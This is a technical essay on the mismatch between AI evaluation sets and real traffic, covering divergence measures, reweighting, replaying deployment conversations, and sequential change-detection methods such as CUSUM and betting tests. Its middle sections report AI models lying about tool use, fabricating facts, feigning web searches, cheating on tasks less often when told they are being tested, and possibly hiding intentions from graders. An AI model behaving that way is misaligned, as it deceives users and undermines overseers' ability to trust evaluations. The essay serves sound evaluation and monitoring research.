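Suppose traffic moves from 50/50 to 70/30 between two categories, each with hundreds of test items. The JSD is 0.021 nats. The evaluators already know the failure rate in each category, so they can work out the new average failure rate without running new tests.

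Suppose instead that traffic keeps its old proportions, except that 2% of it moves into a category with no test items. The empty bin contributes ½ × 0.02 × ln 2, or 0.0069 nats, and the slight shrinkage of the other bins adds about 0.00005. JSD is 0.007 nats, a third of the figure for the harmless change. If the service receives a million messages a day, 20,000 of them are now of a kind that nobody has tested.

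JSD is also symmetric, so a category with 2% of the test items and no traffic scores 0.007, the same as a category with 2% of the traffic and no test items, even though the first case only wastes some of the operator's effort.

Levit and colleagues chose the Jensen-Shannon distance for ProxyDrift, Microsoft's monitor, because it rises sharply when a category is missing from one of the two distributions. But it does so only if the category makes up a large share of the other. On their scale from 0 to 1, the untested 2% scores 0.10, lower than the harmless change, which scores 0.17. The KL divergence of traffic from the evaluation set is infinite if any traffic falls in an untested category, so it can't distinguish a 2% share from a single message.

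### Counting test items in each category

A simple table is more informative than a divergence. The figures here are invented, for a bank's chatbot.

| Category | Test items | Failures | Failure rate | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 300 | 6 | 2% | 63% |
| Account access | 200 | 10 | 5% | 34% |
| Requests for help with fraud | 500 | 100 | 20% | 1% |
| Inheritance | 0 | unknown | unknown | 2% |

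The model failed 116 of the 1,000 items, or 11.6%, but that isn't the failure rate for any real population of customers. Weighting each category's failure rate by its share of traffic gives 0.63 × 2% + 0.34 × 5% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 3.2% of all traffic. The model might fail none or all of the untested inheritance questions, which make up 2% of traffic, so the overall failure rate lies between 3.2% and 5.2%, before allowing for sampling error. An operator should report both that range and the untested share. Quoting one number for the whole service would mean assuming that the model fails untested requests about as often as tested ones.

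Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Each billing item gets a weight of 2.1 (63% of traffic divided by 30% of the items), while each fraud item gets 0.02. The thousand weighted items give only about as much precision as 505 equally weighted ones, and the standard error of the 3.2% is 0.7 percentage points. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) warns that this kind of weighting can be unstable in finite samples. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate phone apps, uses the same ratio for each app but caps it so that no app dominates. The cap introduces some bias, and it doesn't help with an app that has no calibration data, since there is nothing to weight.

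*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) states the two conditions that deployment-weighted scores require. The benchmark must have items in every category that receives traffic, and outcomes within each category must have the same distribution in the test as in use. Counting is enough to check the first condition, but the second is harder to check because a test item and a real request can share a category and still differ in ways that affect the model.

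A category with only three test items has barely been tested. If a model passes all n items, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so 300 passes rule out a rate above 1%, while ten are consistent with a rate as high as 26%. The minimum number of items should depend on how bad a failure would be, which is also why it makes sense to keep 500 fraud items when fraud is only 1% of the traffic.

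Broad categories can hide gaps in coverage just as they hide shifts. An evaluation set whose only account-access questions are about forgotten passwords would count as covering account access. Combining attributes gives finer categories, but with many attributes there are soon more combinations than test items. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) handles the same problem in map-making by choosing weights that match the totals for each attribute separately, a method from survey statistics. These weights are stable, but they can conceal gaps. For example, a test set may include legal documents, long documents and Portuguese documents, but no long legal document in Portuguese.

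Existing benchmarks leave such gaps. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with real questions and found that the benchmarks emphasise science and looking up facts, whereas users want practical knowledge and structured explanations. *BenchBrowser* (2026) searches about 67,000 items from 20 benchmarks for those relevant to a given use, so an evaluator can see which uses have few or no relevant items.

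### Refreshing the evaluation set from private traffic

An operator that finds a mismatch can rebuild the evaluation set. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes how one company did this for requests involving software tools, which make up 12% of the traffic on its internal AI platform. The company matched its benchmark to traffic by subject, number of tools, dialogue stage and number of steps. However, its automatic scorer could not handle some ambiguous items, and filtering them out reduced coverage of requests whose tool calls contain only free text.

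ProxyDrift can rebuild an evaluation set from the labels it already assigns to queries. Every day it counts how often each label occurs and how often pairs of labels occur together. It links the most strongly related label dimensions into a tree, then samples artificial label records from the tree, choosing the root's label first and each later label based on its parent's. Another language model turns each record into a query. Microsoft generates new evaluation data this way every week.

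Levit and colleagues compared the results with Microsoft's old hand-built test set for creating Excel files. The old set had an alignment score of 0.284 against a week of traffic from April 2026, which is in the "bad" band and far below the best synthetic set's 0.917. The Excel agent's scores also depended on the test set. On a five-point scale, a language-model judge gave it 4.29 for accuracy on the old set and 3.71 on the new one, and 3.85 and 3.44 for reliability.

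Levit and colleagues plausibly conclude that conventional test sets inflate scores. But people assembled one set and a language model wrote the other, so the mix of requests may not explain the whole drop. Reweighting the old set to match traffic would have helped separate the two causes. The 0.284 is also weaker evidence against the old set than it seems, because Microsoft's staff built that set to cover the product's functions and did not try to match how often people use them.

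Matching the evaluation set to traffic can even reduce its coverage. A set of 1,000 items drawn in proportion to traffic contains, on average, one item from a category with 0.1% of requests, and has a 37% chance of containing none. For another experiment, Levit and colleagues built a set of 450 queries that covers every label value, including rare ones. An operator needs both a matched set to estimate everyday performance and a deliberately unbalanced one to test for rare dangers.

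### Replaying real conversations before release

Synthetic queries can be avoided altogether if the operator may use real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI tests a new model on conversations that users had with the previous one:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations, and keep everything up to and including each message.
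2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each known kind. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast for release.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

They applied this method to four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The sample included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and it excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply only to that part of the traffic.

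For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour. This selection shows good and bad forecasts, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

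OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across releases. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had run a search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

Simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Both methods could forecast 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and challenging prompts in 7.

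Simulation was closer than a no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Many rates barely moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a no-change forecast. Where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, simulation was closer in 8 of 11 categories. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, but even a no-change forecast would correlate well because the rates differ more than a hundredfold between categories.

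The team reports that it registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, later improved the pipeline, and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team then found two errors in the baselines, and correcting them made simulation look worse. The p-value for simulation's advantage over challenging prompts rose from 0.006 to 0.047, and the team no longer calls that result confirmatory.

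Comparing two replays helps separate the sources of error. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 shows how much error comes from differences between the replay environment and the real one. Replaying GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4 adds the effect of older prompts. The environment caused most of the largest errors, and with a perfect environment the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in prompts between these two releases therefore mattered, but it was not the main source of error. Misbehaviour rates also typically varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. This suggests taking the reference from the most recent weeks, though system prompt changes in the same period make that comparison less clear.

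The simulation found one new kind of misbehaviour, calculator hacking, which an audit of the replayed conversations would have exposed before GPT-5.1 introduced it. This is thin evidence of what such an audit can catch, because it is only one failure and a common one. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Coverage is also a limit here, because old conversations cannot contain the requests that a new tool will attract, and each replay generates only one reply. The graders rely on the model's written reasoning to recognise some kinds of deception, so they would miss these if the model hid its intentions there. Agents are even harder to replay, because their next step depends on files and services that have since changed. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the tools' responses. With access to the original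 files and logs, its imitations fooled another model 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if real and simulated runs were indistinguishable.

Outsiders cannot read OpenAI's logs, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of older conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories closest to agents' work than in the rest. Reweighting WildChat would not help much because it has few conversations of that kind.

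### How easily models tell tests from real use

Replaying real conversations also addresses evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways with GPT-5.2. They asked the model to label whole transcripts as evaluation or real use, searched its reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and searched the same reasoning for "metagaming", or reasoning about how its overseers will judge it.

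| Sign of awareness | Traditional evaluations | Real traffic | Simulated traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the transcript an evaluation when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Says its alignment is being tested | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) | 0.018% | within 2.6 times the real rate |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% | within 2.6 times the real rate |

Most of the labels were based on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that the model misclassified as tests mostly came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

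Labels this accurate imply a JSD of at least 0.55 nats between traditional evaluations and real traffic, by the accuracy bound for a classifier test. The maximum is 0.693 nats. The similar rates for real and simulated traffic are weaker evidence that those two match, because a better detector might distinguish them.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 413 evaluation transcripts and 333 from real use. It reports AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The models scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and within each company's family the newest model scored highest.

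These scores partly depend on how Li and colleagues assembled the transcripts. The evaluation transcripts contain more short questions, while the real ones contain more coding sessions. The real transcripts came from public sources and probably don't match any single company's traffic. The scores also depend on how the question is worded, and a fixed set of questions lowered AUROC by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen for each model.

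They also found that the identity of the model that wrote the replies in a real transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. A change of model can therefore look like a change in what users ask. Regenerating the latest messages with the judge's own model did not remove the effect, even when they replaced nine messages. Deployment simulation also keeps the old model's earlier replies, though in OpenAI's study the old and new models came from the same family.

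The UK AI Security Institute tried to separate two sources of awareness, the task and the surroundings. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) summarised the tasks in logs of the institute's staff using the coding assistant Claude Code. They ran these tasks again in a simulated environment, where a language model played the user and the tools. This gave them the same tasks in real and artificial surroundings. They then used the simulator for scenarios that offered a model the chance to sabotage AI safety research.

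When shown a real and a simulated version of ordinary work, most models picked out the simulation no more often than chance. The best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Writing style may explain some of that accuracy, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the real transcripts and each judge wrote its own simulated ones. The sabotage scenarios remained easy to recognise, and the models often cited the high stakes as the reason.

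Better simulation may not remove that kind of awareness. Souly and colleagues argue that the awareness would be less of a problem if the same tasks came up in real use, because the model would be equally suspicious there. But few people have yet asked a model to do these tasks, so there is little real traffic to compare with. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, but acknowledge that a model might sabotage only when confident that nobody would catch it.

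### Why input statistics cannot settle the matter

Separability matters because a model may behave differently on test items and real requests. Suppose it fails 1% of the requests it classifies as tests and 10% of the others. If it classifies 99% of test items and 5% of real requests as tests, it will fail 1.1% of the evaluation and 9.6% of real traffic. Even if the JSD between the two sets were zero for topic, length and language, reweighting would still give the wrong failure rate for real traffic.

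A more sensitive statistic might detect the cues that reveal that an input is a test, but it could not show whether those cues affect the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A small change to the input can change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. No monitor of topics or prompt length would have detected the added line. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

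Models can also do worse in evaluations than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety evaluations and in comparable real-use decisions, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing substantially raised its success rate when the description was correct and lowered it when the description was wrong. This may help explain peralice's result, since the added line also included what the benchmark measured.

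A model may recognize that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from real ones in their internal activity. The developers of a model called Beam treat its statements that it is being tested as a warning sign that a safety test is unrealistic, but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that the model may be aware even when it makes no such statement.

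Even a good measurement of evaluation awareness doesn't show how much it affects behaviour. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for it in audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 43% of transcripts the company linked an internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much those choices changed, or whether they made the model look safer or less safe. Estimating this requires comparing behaviour on similar decisions in tests and in real use, and Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI has started to track the difference directly.

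## Detecting the moment of change with sequential tests

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single comparison, but an operator who checks the inputs every week makes 52 comparisons a year. If nothing changes and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and the expected number is 2.6. Weekly tests against the same reference are not quite independent, because an unrepresentative reference raises every week's divergence. This dependence lowers the 93% somewhat but makes false alarms cluster.

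The simplest fix is to divide the 5% false-alarm rate among the weeks, giving each about 0.1%. With ten bins and 1,000 inputs in each sample, the JSD threshold then rises from 0.0042 to 0.0070 nats, and the chance of detecting a quarter-standard-deviation shift in a given week falls from about 99% to 83%. Each test also ignores data from earlier weeks, so a shift slightly too small to detect in one week produces no stronger evidence after ten.

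The choice of method depends on when the analyst has to decide whether a change has occurred. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, distinguish between finding breaks in a finished series and raising an alarm while the data are still arriving. An operator watching a live service has to decide without the later data that an auditor reading last year's logs can use.

### Cutting a finished series in two

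JSD can locate breaks as well as compare two fixed samples. Researchers developed the method for DNA, where the "series" is a string of letters, but it works for any sequence of categories. For every possible cut, the analyst computes the shares of each category to its left and right, and then a version of JSD that weights each side by its length:

D = H(whole) − (n_L/N) H(left) − (n_R/N) H(right)

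Here N is the length of the series, n_L and n_R are the lengths of the two sides of the cut, and H is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The analyst cuts where D is largest, then repeats the search within each piece until no cut is convincing.

This is the same as comparing two explanations of the data, one in which the whole series has a single set of shares and one in which each side has its own. Li's *New Stopping Criteria for Segmenting DNA Sequences* shows that the log of the ratio of their maximum likelihoods is exactly N × D. Suppose billing questions make up 50% of a chatbot's first 500 messages and 70% of the next 500. D at the midpoint is 0.021 nats, so N × D is 21, and the data are about 1.3 billion times more likely under the two-part explanation.

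Separate distributions before and after a cut always fit the data at least as well as a single distribution, so the analyst needs a threshold. If the cut is fixed in advance and nothing has changed, 2N × D follows a chi-square distribution. But the analyst has picked the best of 999 cuts, and the largest of those values is usually higher than the value at a fixed cut, so a threshold from that distribution would be too low.

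Neighbouring cuts share almost all of their data, so 999 cuts amount to far fewer independent tests. *Simplifying the mosaic description of DNA sequences* (Azad, Rao and colleagues) describes an approximation that raises the chi-square probability to the power of an "effective number" of cuts. This number grows with the logarithm of N, and its exact value comes from simulation. If it were ten, the ordinary 5% threshold would produce false alarms in 40% of unchanged series. With two categories, the threshold for 2N × D would have to rise from 3.84 to about 7.8 to bring that rate back to 5%. (The full formula also rescales D slightly.) The chatbot's value of 42 is well above this higher threshold.

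Li objects that any significance level is arbitrary, and that on long sequences even a strict one leaves too many cuts. Li instead uses the Bayesian information criterion, accepting a cut only if 2N × D exceeds ln N times the number of extra parameters. Splitting a two-category series adds two parameters, one more share and the position of the cut, so the threshold for 1,000 messages is 13.8. For the four letters of DNA, this rule is equivalent to a significance level of about 1 in 70,000 at N = 1,000, and it is far stricter for longer sequences. The rule missed two known elements on one yeast chromosome, which Li accepts in exchange for fewer false positives.

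Azad and colleagues tested segmentation on DNA sequences whose boundaries they knew. They inserted three pieces of bacterial DNA into a uniform stretch of about 100,000 letters of human DNA. The method found all six boundaries to within 364 letters, along with one false boundary. It did worse when they inserted pieces from two species of bacteria, where the best setting gave 18 segments instead of 13.

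An early cut in recursive segmentation compares two long stretches that may each contain further breaks, so its best position can change once those breaks are known. In *Extending the Recursive Jensen-Shannon Segmentation of Biological Sequences*, Cheong, Stodghill and colleagues (2009) therefore move each boundary to the best position between its current neighbours, and repeat until no boundary moves.

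### Breaks in the Dow Jones index

Wong, Lian and Cheong (2009), in *Macroeconomic Phase Transitions Detected from the Dow Jones Industrial Average Time Series*, applied this method to half-hourly values of the index from January 1997 to August 2008. They assumed changes in the index follow a normal distribution within each segment, with a mean and variance that can differ between segments. They use the name "Jensen-Shannon divergence" for the total log-likelihood ratio for these distributions, which can exceed ln 2.

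The first cut in *Causal Links Between US Economic Sectors* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2009) fell in mid-2003, when a four-year period of growth began, and had a very large log-likelihood ratio of about 2,000. The next two cuts fell in mid-2002, at the market's low, and in mid-2007, at the start of the subprime crisis. Recomputing the 2003 cut between these two neighbours moved it slightly and raised its ratio to about 3,500.

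Later cuts were much less clear. Wong and colleagues stopped when the ratio fell below 10, a threshold they chose by inspection. They then checked the segments by eye to decide whether to remove very short ones and subdivide very long ones. They ended with 116 segments using changes in the index and 119 using changes in its logarithm.

Lee and colleagues defend the threshold with simulated series of 821 normally distributed values with no break, in which the highest ratio generally stays below 10. For this model, Li's rule gives a threshold of 10.1 for a series of that length and 15.5 for a series of 31,560 half-hours, so 10 is reasonable for short series but lenient for long ones. Real returns also have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which makes spurious breaks more likely. Because people made some of the decisions by eye, nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate for the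 final list.

Wong and colleagues call the breaks robust because 85 of them appear in both versions to within a day, including 37 in the same half-hour. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds because both versions use the same index and almost the same numbers. The versions also differ in the period of most interest, late July 2007 to early March 2008, where one has 7 segments and the other 14, with four boundaries in common. The exact number of breaks is therefore doubtful, though the largest ones are convincing.

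### Divergence readings for 2008 and 2020

A simpler approach compares each year with the one before. Noguer i Alonso (2025), in *Financial Information Theory*, sorted daily returns on a fund that tracks the S&P 500 into 50 bins and computed the KL divergence between consecutive years from 2000 to 2025. The divergence exceeded 0.9 nats in the 2008–09 financial crisis, reached about 0.91 between 2019 and 2020, and was typically below 0.3 in calm periods. The alarm threshold was the mean plus two standard deviations (0.28 + 2 × 0.18 = 0.64 nats). Noguer i Alonso reports that this threshold identifies all major disruptions.

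The crises were real, but the KL readings are hard to interpret because a trading year has only 252 days, or about five for each of the 50 bins. If the bins are equally filled, the chi-square approximation gives an average KL of about 0.19 nats even when nothing has changed, so much of a "calm" reading may be noise.

Empty bins may explain much of the size of the large readings. Noguer i Alonso gives empty bins a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, so each day that falls in a bin with no days from the other year adds about 0.07 nats. Thirteen such days would reach 0.9. The printed formula also swaps the two years and multiplies by the bin width, so it is unclear exactly what the published numbers measure.

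The threshold is no better supported, because it rests on about 24 annual comparisons and appears to have been set using the same years it then classifies. Noguer i Alonso acknowledges that formal inference typically requires resampling, but still proposes using the readings to adjust Value at Risk, a standard estimate of how much a portfolio could lose. The adjustment would have multiplied the 2020 figure by 4.5. An annual comparison would also have been of little use to a trader in March 2020, because the year had nine months left.

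### How CUSUM accumulates evidence

Live monitoring needs a statistic that carries evidence forward without waiting for a window to fill. The standard choice is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Let f₀ be the distribution before the change and f₁ the distribution after it. The statistic starts at W₀ = 0, and each new observation xₙ updates it:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln[f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)])

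The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold b. Before the change, the logarithm is negative on average, so W keeps falling back to zero. After the change, the logarithm averages KL(f₁‖f₀), which is positive, so W climbs. Resetting W at zero prevents a long period before the change from building up a negative total that later evidence would have to offset.

Suppose f₀ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the change raises the mean to 0.25. The logarithm of the ratio is then 0.25x − 0.031. An observation of 1.2 raises W from 0 to 0.269. If the next observation is −0.5, W falls to 0.113. If it is −1 instead, W would fall below zero, so it resets to 0.

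Two averages describe how well such a procedure works. The average run length is the expected number of observations before a false alarm if nothing ever changes, and the detection delay is the expected number between a change and the alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between them with a simulated series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner but caused a false alarm at observation 112.

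If b is the logarithm of the required run length, the delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln(run length) / KL(f₁‖f₀)

For the quarter-standard-deviation shift, KL is 0.25²/2, or 0.031. With one false alarm per 10,000 observations, the delay is 9.21/0.03125, or about 295 observations.

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | KL, nats | Delay, one false alarm per 10,000 | Delay, one false alarm per 1,000,000 |
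|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.008 | 1,179 | 1,768 |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 295 | 442 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 | 111 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 | 28 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer increases the delay by only 50%, while halving the size of the shift quadruples the delay. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the same formula as a lower bound on the average delay of any procedure, so no method can do substantially better when the required run length is long.

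The formula is accurate only for very long run lengths. Under David Siegmund's more accurate approximation, the threshold of 9.21 gives a false alarm about once per 430,000 observations, far less often than the required once per 10,000. Lowering the threshold to match the required rate exactly cuts the delay to about 150 observations.

A fixed test on batches of 520 inputs, which detects the same shift 80% of the time at the 5% level, also gives about one false alarm per 10,000 inputs. But it takes 650 inputs on average to detect the shift, even if the shift begins exactly at the start of a batch. However, part of CUSUM's advantage comes from assuming that both distributions are known exactly, whereas the batch test has to estimate the reference distribution from a sample.

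The run length also has to suit the volume of traffic. For a chatbot that handles 5,000 messages a week, one false alarm per 10,000 messages means one every two weeks. Reducing that to one a year requires a run length of 260,000 messages, which by the simple formula increases the detection delay from 295 messages to 399.

### From conversations to scores

CUSUM requires the probability of each observation before and after the change, and nobody can write down such probabilities for free text. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) proposes reducing each interaction (including the prompt, the response and any feedback from users or tools) to a score and monitoring the sequence of scores. The score could measure refusals, the quality of retrieved information or agreement with human corrections. An alarm might lead operators to review interactions or suspend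 a feature. Xie suggests that they should also suspend any guarantee about the model's reliability until they have re-established that guarantee on new data.

The proposal is a position paper with no experiments, so it gives no evidence about which scores work, but the detection delay can be calculated for an example. Suppose 1% of messages to a bank's chatbot ask for help with fraud, and the operator wants to detect a doubling of that share. Each fraud request adds ln(0.02/0.01), or 0.693, to W, and every other message subtracts 0.010. The KL divergence is 0.0039 nats, so if the operator accepts one false alarm a year, the detection delay is about 3,200 messages, or four and a half days at 5,000 messages a week.

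A category that never occurred in the reference makes both the likelihood ratio and KL divergence infinite. A single labelling error would then trigger the alarm, so the operator should assign unseen categories a small probability.

### When the new distribution is unknown

The operator rarely knows what a change will look like, and a wrong guess can delay or prevent detection. If the operator tunes CUSUM to a shift of one standard deviation and the real shift is a quarter of that, the delay is about 520 observations, compared with about 150 for a CUSUM tuned to the real shift at the same false-alarm rate, again by Siegmund's approximation. If the mean falls instead of rising, W decreases faster than before the change, and an alarm becomes even less likely. A second CUSUM can detect downward shifts, but neither is designed to detect other changes, such as a change in how two features are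 related.

Wang and Xie review several more flexible versions. The generalised likelihood ratio fits a new distribution to the data since each possible starting time of the change. This takes more computation as the series grows, so in practice analysts limit the search to a recent window. Adaptive CUSUM takes less computation because it inserts a running estimate of the new mean into the ordinary recursion. Both usually assume a family of distributions, such as the normal, with only its parameters unknown.

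An econometric method that Chia-Shang James Chu, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published in 1996 does not require a description of the new distribution. The analyst fits a model to a historical period believed to be stable, then adds up its forecast errors on new data. The method raises an alarm when the sum crosses a boundary that widens over time, just fast enough to keep the total chance of a false alarm at, say, 5% however long monitoring lasts. Because the boundary widens, later breaks take longer to detect. The method may also miss a change that leaves the average forecast error at zero.

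Bayesian online detection instead assigns probabilities to the unknowns. In the version Ryan Adams and David MacKay published in 2007, the program keeps a probability for every possible time since the last change. After each observation, the stretch since the last change either continues or ends, and the program weights each possibility by how well it predicted the observation.

Each stretch between changes is a regime, a period in which the data follow one stable pattern. Suppose the prior chance of a change at any step is 1%, and the observation is twice as probable under a new regime as under the current one. The probability that a change has just happened then rises to about 2%. The analyst needs to choose a family of distributions and a prior over its parameters, but doesn't have to specify the new distribution itself. The prior must also cover how often changes occur, and if it is wrong,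 an alarm at 95% probability does not guarantee any particular false-alarm rate.

### Tests by betting

A betting test treats monitoring as a game against the null hypothesis that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with one unit of money and stakes some of it on each new observation, at odds that are fair if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, no strategy can increase the bettor's expected wealth, so the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. An operator who raises the alarm at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, no matter how long the test runs or how often anyone checks the result.

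Suppose half of a chatbot's messages normally concern billing, and the bettor suspects that the share is now 70%. A billing message multiplies the bettor's wealth by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and any other message multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If the share is still 50%, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If it is 70%, the logarithm of wealth grows by an average of 0.082 per message, which is the KL divergence between the two distributions. At that rate, wealth reaches 20 after about 36 messages.

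A bettor who starts too early has a problem. If the share stays at 50% for the first 1,000 messages, the logarithm of wealth falls by about 87, and recovering the loss after the change takes more than 1,000 further messages. CUSUM avoids this by resetting to zero. A betting test can avoid it by starting a new game with a fresh unit at every observation and adding up the wealth in all of them. With M for the total and r for the return on the latest observation, the update is

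Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λrₜ)

where λ controls the size of the bet.

This changes the guarantee to a lower bound on the average run length, the expected number of observations before a false alarm. Under the null hypothesis, the expected total is at most the money put in, which grows by one unit per observation, so raising an alarm when the total reaches 1/α gives an average run length of at least 1/α. A threshold of 20 guarantees an average of only 20 observations between false alarms, and guaranteeing an average of 10,000 requires a threshold of 10,000.

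### Betting on text and images

The main attraction for AI monitoring is that the bettor may change strategy at any time, provided each bet comes before the observation it concerns. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use this freedom to let the monitor learn what kind of shift to look for:

1. Take the observations so far, estimate when a change might have happened, and train a classifier to distinguish those before that point from those after it.
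2. Score the next observation with this classifier.
3. Subtract the average score of a separate calibration set, collected before monitoring began. The difference is the return r.
4. Update M with λ = 0.5, and raise an alarm if it reaches 1/α.

The calibration set stands in for the unknown original distribution, an idea Zhou and colleagues take from the 1996 econometric work. The classifier must never train on the calibration set, because that would bias the comparison in step 3.

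They trained one version of the classifier on embeddings and another on the answers to yes-or-no questions that a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, proposed about the data. An ensemble averaged the two. They compared these adaptive monitors with fixed ones that tested for a direction of change chosen in advance. They used 30 calibration items throughout.

| Data | What changed | Fastest adaptive monitor |
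|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rose from 52% to 88% | Language-model questions |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% | Ensemble |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rose from 30% to 95% | Ensemble, with the others close behind |
| Doctors' edits to AI-written notes | The vendor updated the AI model | Ensemble and embeddings |

Adaptive monitors generally detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same nominal false-alarm level. In the reviews, even a fixed monitor aimed specifically at ambiance was slow, probably because a short description of a change is a poor guide to how it appears in embeddings. For yellow bills, however, the fixed monitor with the right description was among the fastest after the top two.

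The medical notes came from rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, in the 60 days before and after the update. The questions helped explain what had changed. In one run, the share of notes whose draft seemed to contain unnecessary non-clinical information fell from 93% to 60%, consistent with doctors' reports that the new drafts were more concise. The hospital's AI team found the version with questions more useful for this reason, though it was not the fastest and was expensive, with a median cost of $13.59 for a stream of 250 notes.

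The guarantee is exact only as the calibration set becomes infinitely large. In simulations without a change, 30 calibration items were enough to meet the target run length in nearly every setting, and the clearest failure came with 10 items and a target of 10,000. Zhou and colleagues tested false alarms on real reviews and photographs only for the versions without a language model. They argue that the result carries over to the versions with one because the language model only chooses features from past data. This is reasonable as long as the model's labelling doesn't drift.

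Their experiments also allowed far more false alarms than most services could tolerate. The thresholds included values around 300, which at 5,000 messages a week only guarantees a limit of about 17 false alarms a week. The longest streams had only 350 observations, so the comparison of speeds may not hold at the thresholds a busy chatbot would need. They also built the streams by drawing items at random from before and after each change, which removes any dependence between consecutive items.

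## When the data are dependent and regimes recur

The thresholds calculated so far assume that inputs are independent and that, when nothing is wrong, they all come from one fixed distribution. Market returns violate both assumptions, because large price moves cluster and calm years alternate with turbulent ones. Chatbot traffic does too, because one user or agent may send hundreds of near-identical prompts, and Saturday's requests differ from Tuesday's every week.

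### Counting the independent observations

Suppose each value in a series has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it, 0.81 with the one before that, and so on. The variance of the average is then larger than for independent values by a factor of

1 + 2(0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19

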